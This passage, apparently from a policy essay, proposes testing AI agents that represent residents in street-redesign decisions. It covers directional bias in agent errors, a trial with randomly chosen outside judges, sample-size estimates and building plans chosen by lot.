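Drift towards a default position is particularly harmful because the errors all favour the same side. Suppose 550 of 1,000 residents oppose a plan and 450 support it. If each agent has a 20 per cent chance of getting its resident's view wrong, about 530 agents will oppose the plan and the majority will still be correct. If the model instead leans towards approval, so that 20 per cent of the opponents' agents switch sides and every supporter's agent is correct, only 440 agents will oppose the plan. The majority will then be wrong, even though the share of agents that represent their resident correctly has risen from 80 to 89 per cent. Adding another 10,000 agents with the same lean would not correct the result, but would make it look more certain.

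Testers should therefore check which way errors lean as well as how many there are, and do so separately for small groups. Agents that represent most residents accurately could still misrepresent nearly all the wheelchair users.

### A trial with outsiders as judges

None of these studies asked people who were affected but had not taken part whether the agents' decision was good for them. A council could test this on 20 streets it already has money to rebuild. For each street, agents representing groups such as shopkeepers, drivers and disabled residents would bargain over one plan, with a mediator applying a rule fixed in advance. A single AI planner, told to serve everyone affected, would draw up a second plan. A panel of randomly chosen local people would produce a third over several evenings, with a human facilitator. Comparing these with the council's ordinary plan would show whether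 any of them improved on current practice.

The four methods would need the same budget and the same facts. If the advocate agents could read interviews with 200 residents while the single planner had only a map, the advocates might win because they had more information, and the comparison would not measure the value of separate representatives. Both should also run on the same model. Real people should supply the interviews, as they did for Mushkani, and check a short summary of their views before the agents start work.

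The single planner is not necessarily impartial just because its instructions say it is. PoliCon tested whether models can draft political compromises, using 2,225 records from the European Parliament, and found that models without specific guidance favoured the dominant party's positions. A planner with the same tendency might serve drivers well and overlook the few people who need a dropped kerb. Researchers could test for this by changing which group is largest in the description and seeing how the plan changes.

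The judges would be a random sample of people affected by the new street, including those who live around the corner or pass through by bus. Anyone who had given an interview, sat on the panel or had an agent would be excluded. Each judge would see two plans for the same street, unlabelled and in random order, with an independent estimate of their effects on traffic, noise and flooding. They would say which plan they preferred for themselves, which they thought better for everybody affected, and whether they could accept each one. The first two questions would be separate because a driver might want extra parking but think a wider pavement better for the public.

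In a large experiment published in 2024, Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine" turned the written views of each small group into a shared statement, then revised it in response to the members' criticisms. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. They were judging statements based on their own groups' views, so a trial of whether agents serve the public interest would also need judges from outside the groups.

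A preference of that size takes many people to detect. If 55 per cent of those affected truly preferred one method's plans to another's, researchers would need about 780 clear choices for an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result. If half of the judges had no preference, as in Montreal, researchers would need roughly 1,600 judges for each pair of methods. They should spread the judges over all 20 streets, because even 1,600 people's opinions about one street would be a poor guide to opinions about another.

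Researchers should not judge a plan by the average response alone, because a plan that 70 per cent of people prefer might leave blind residents unable to cross the street. Before seeing any results, they should name the groups whose answers they will report separately and say what level of objection would count against a plan. They will also need more judges from small groups than a random sample would supply. They cannot interview the residents of 2060, so for effects such as flooding they would have to rely on forecasts and on people willing to judge those forecasts on future residents' behalf.

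People can also misjudge a plan from a drawing. The council could therefore choose one plan for each street by lot, build it, and ask a new sample of residents about it a year later. With only five streets for each method, there would be too few accidents to compare, but a few hundred interviews could show whether people use the crossings and whether the shops have lost customers. Many councillors would dislike leaving the choice to chance. They could first reject any plan they would be unwilling to defend in public, as long as they didn't know which method had produced it, and then draw lots among the rest.
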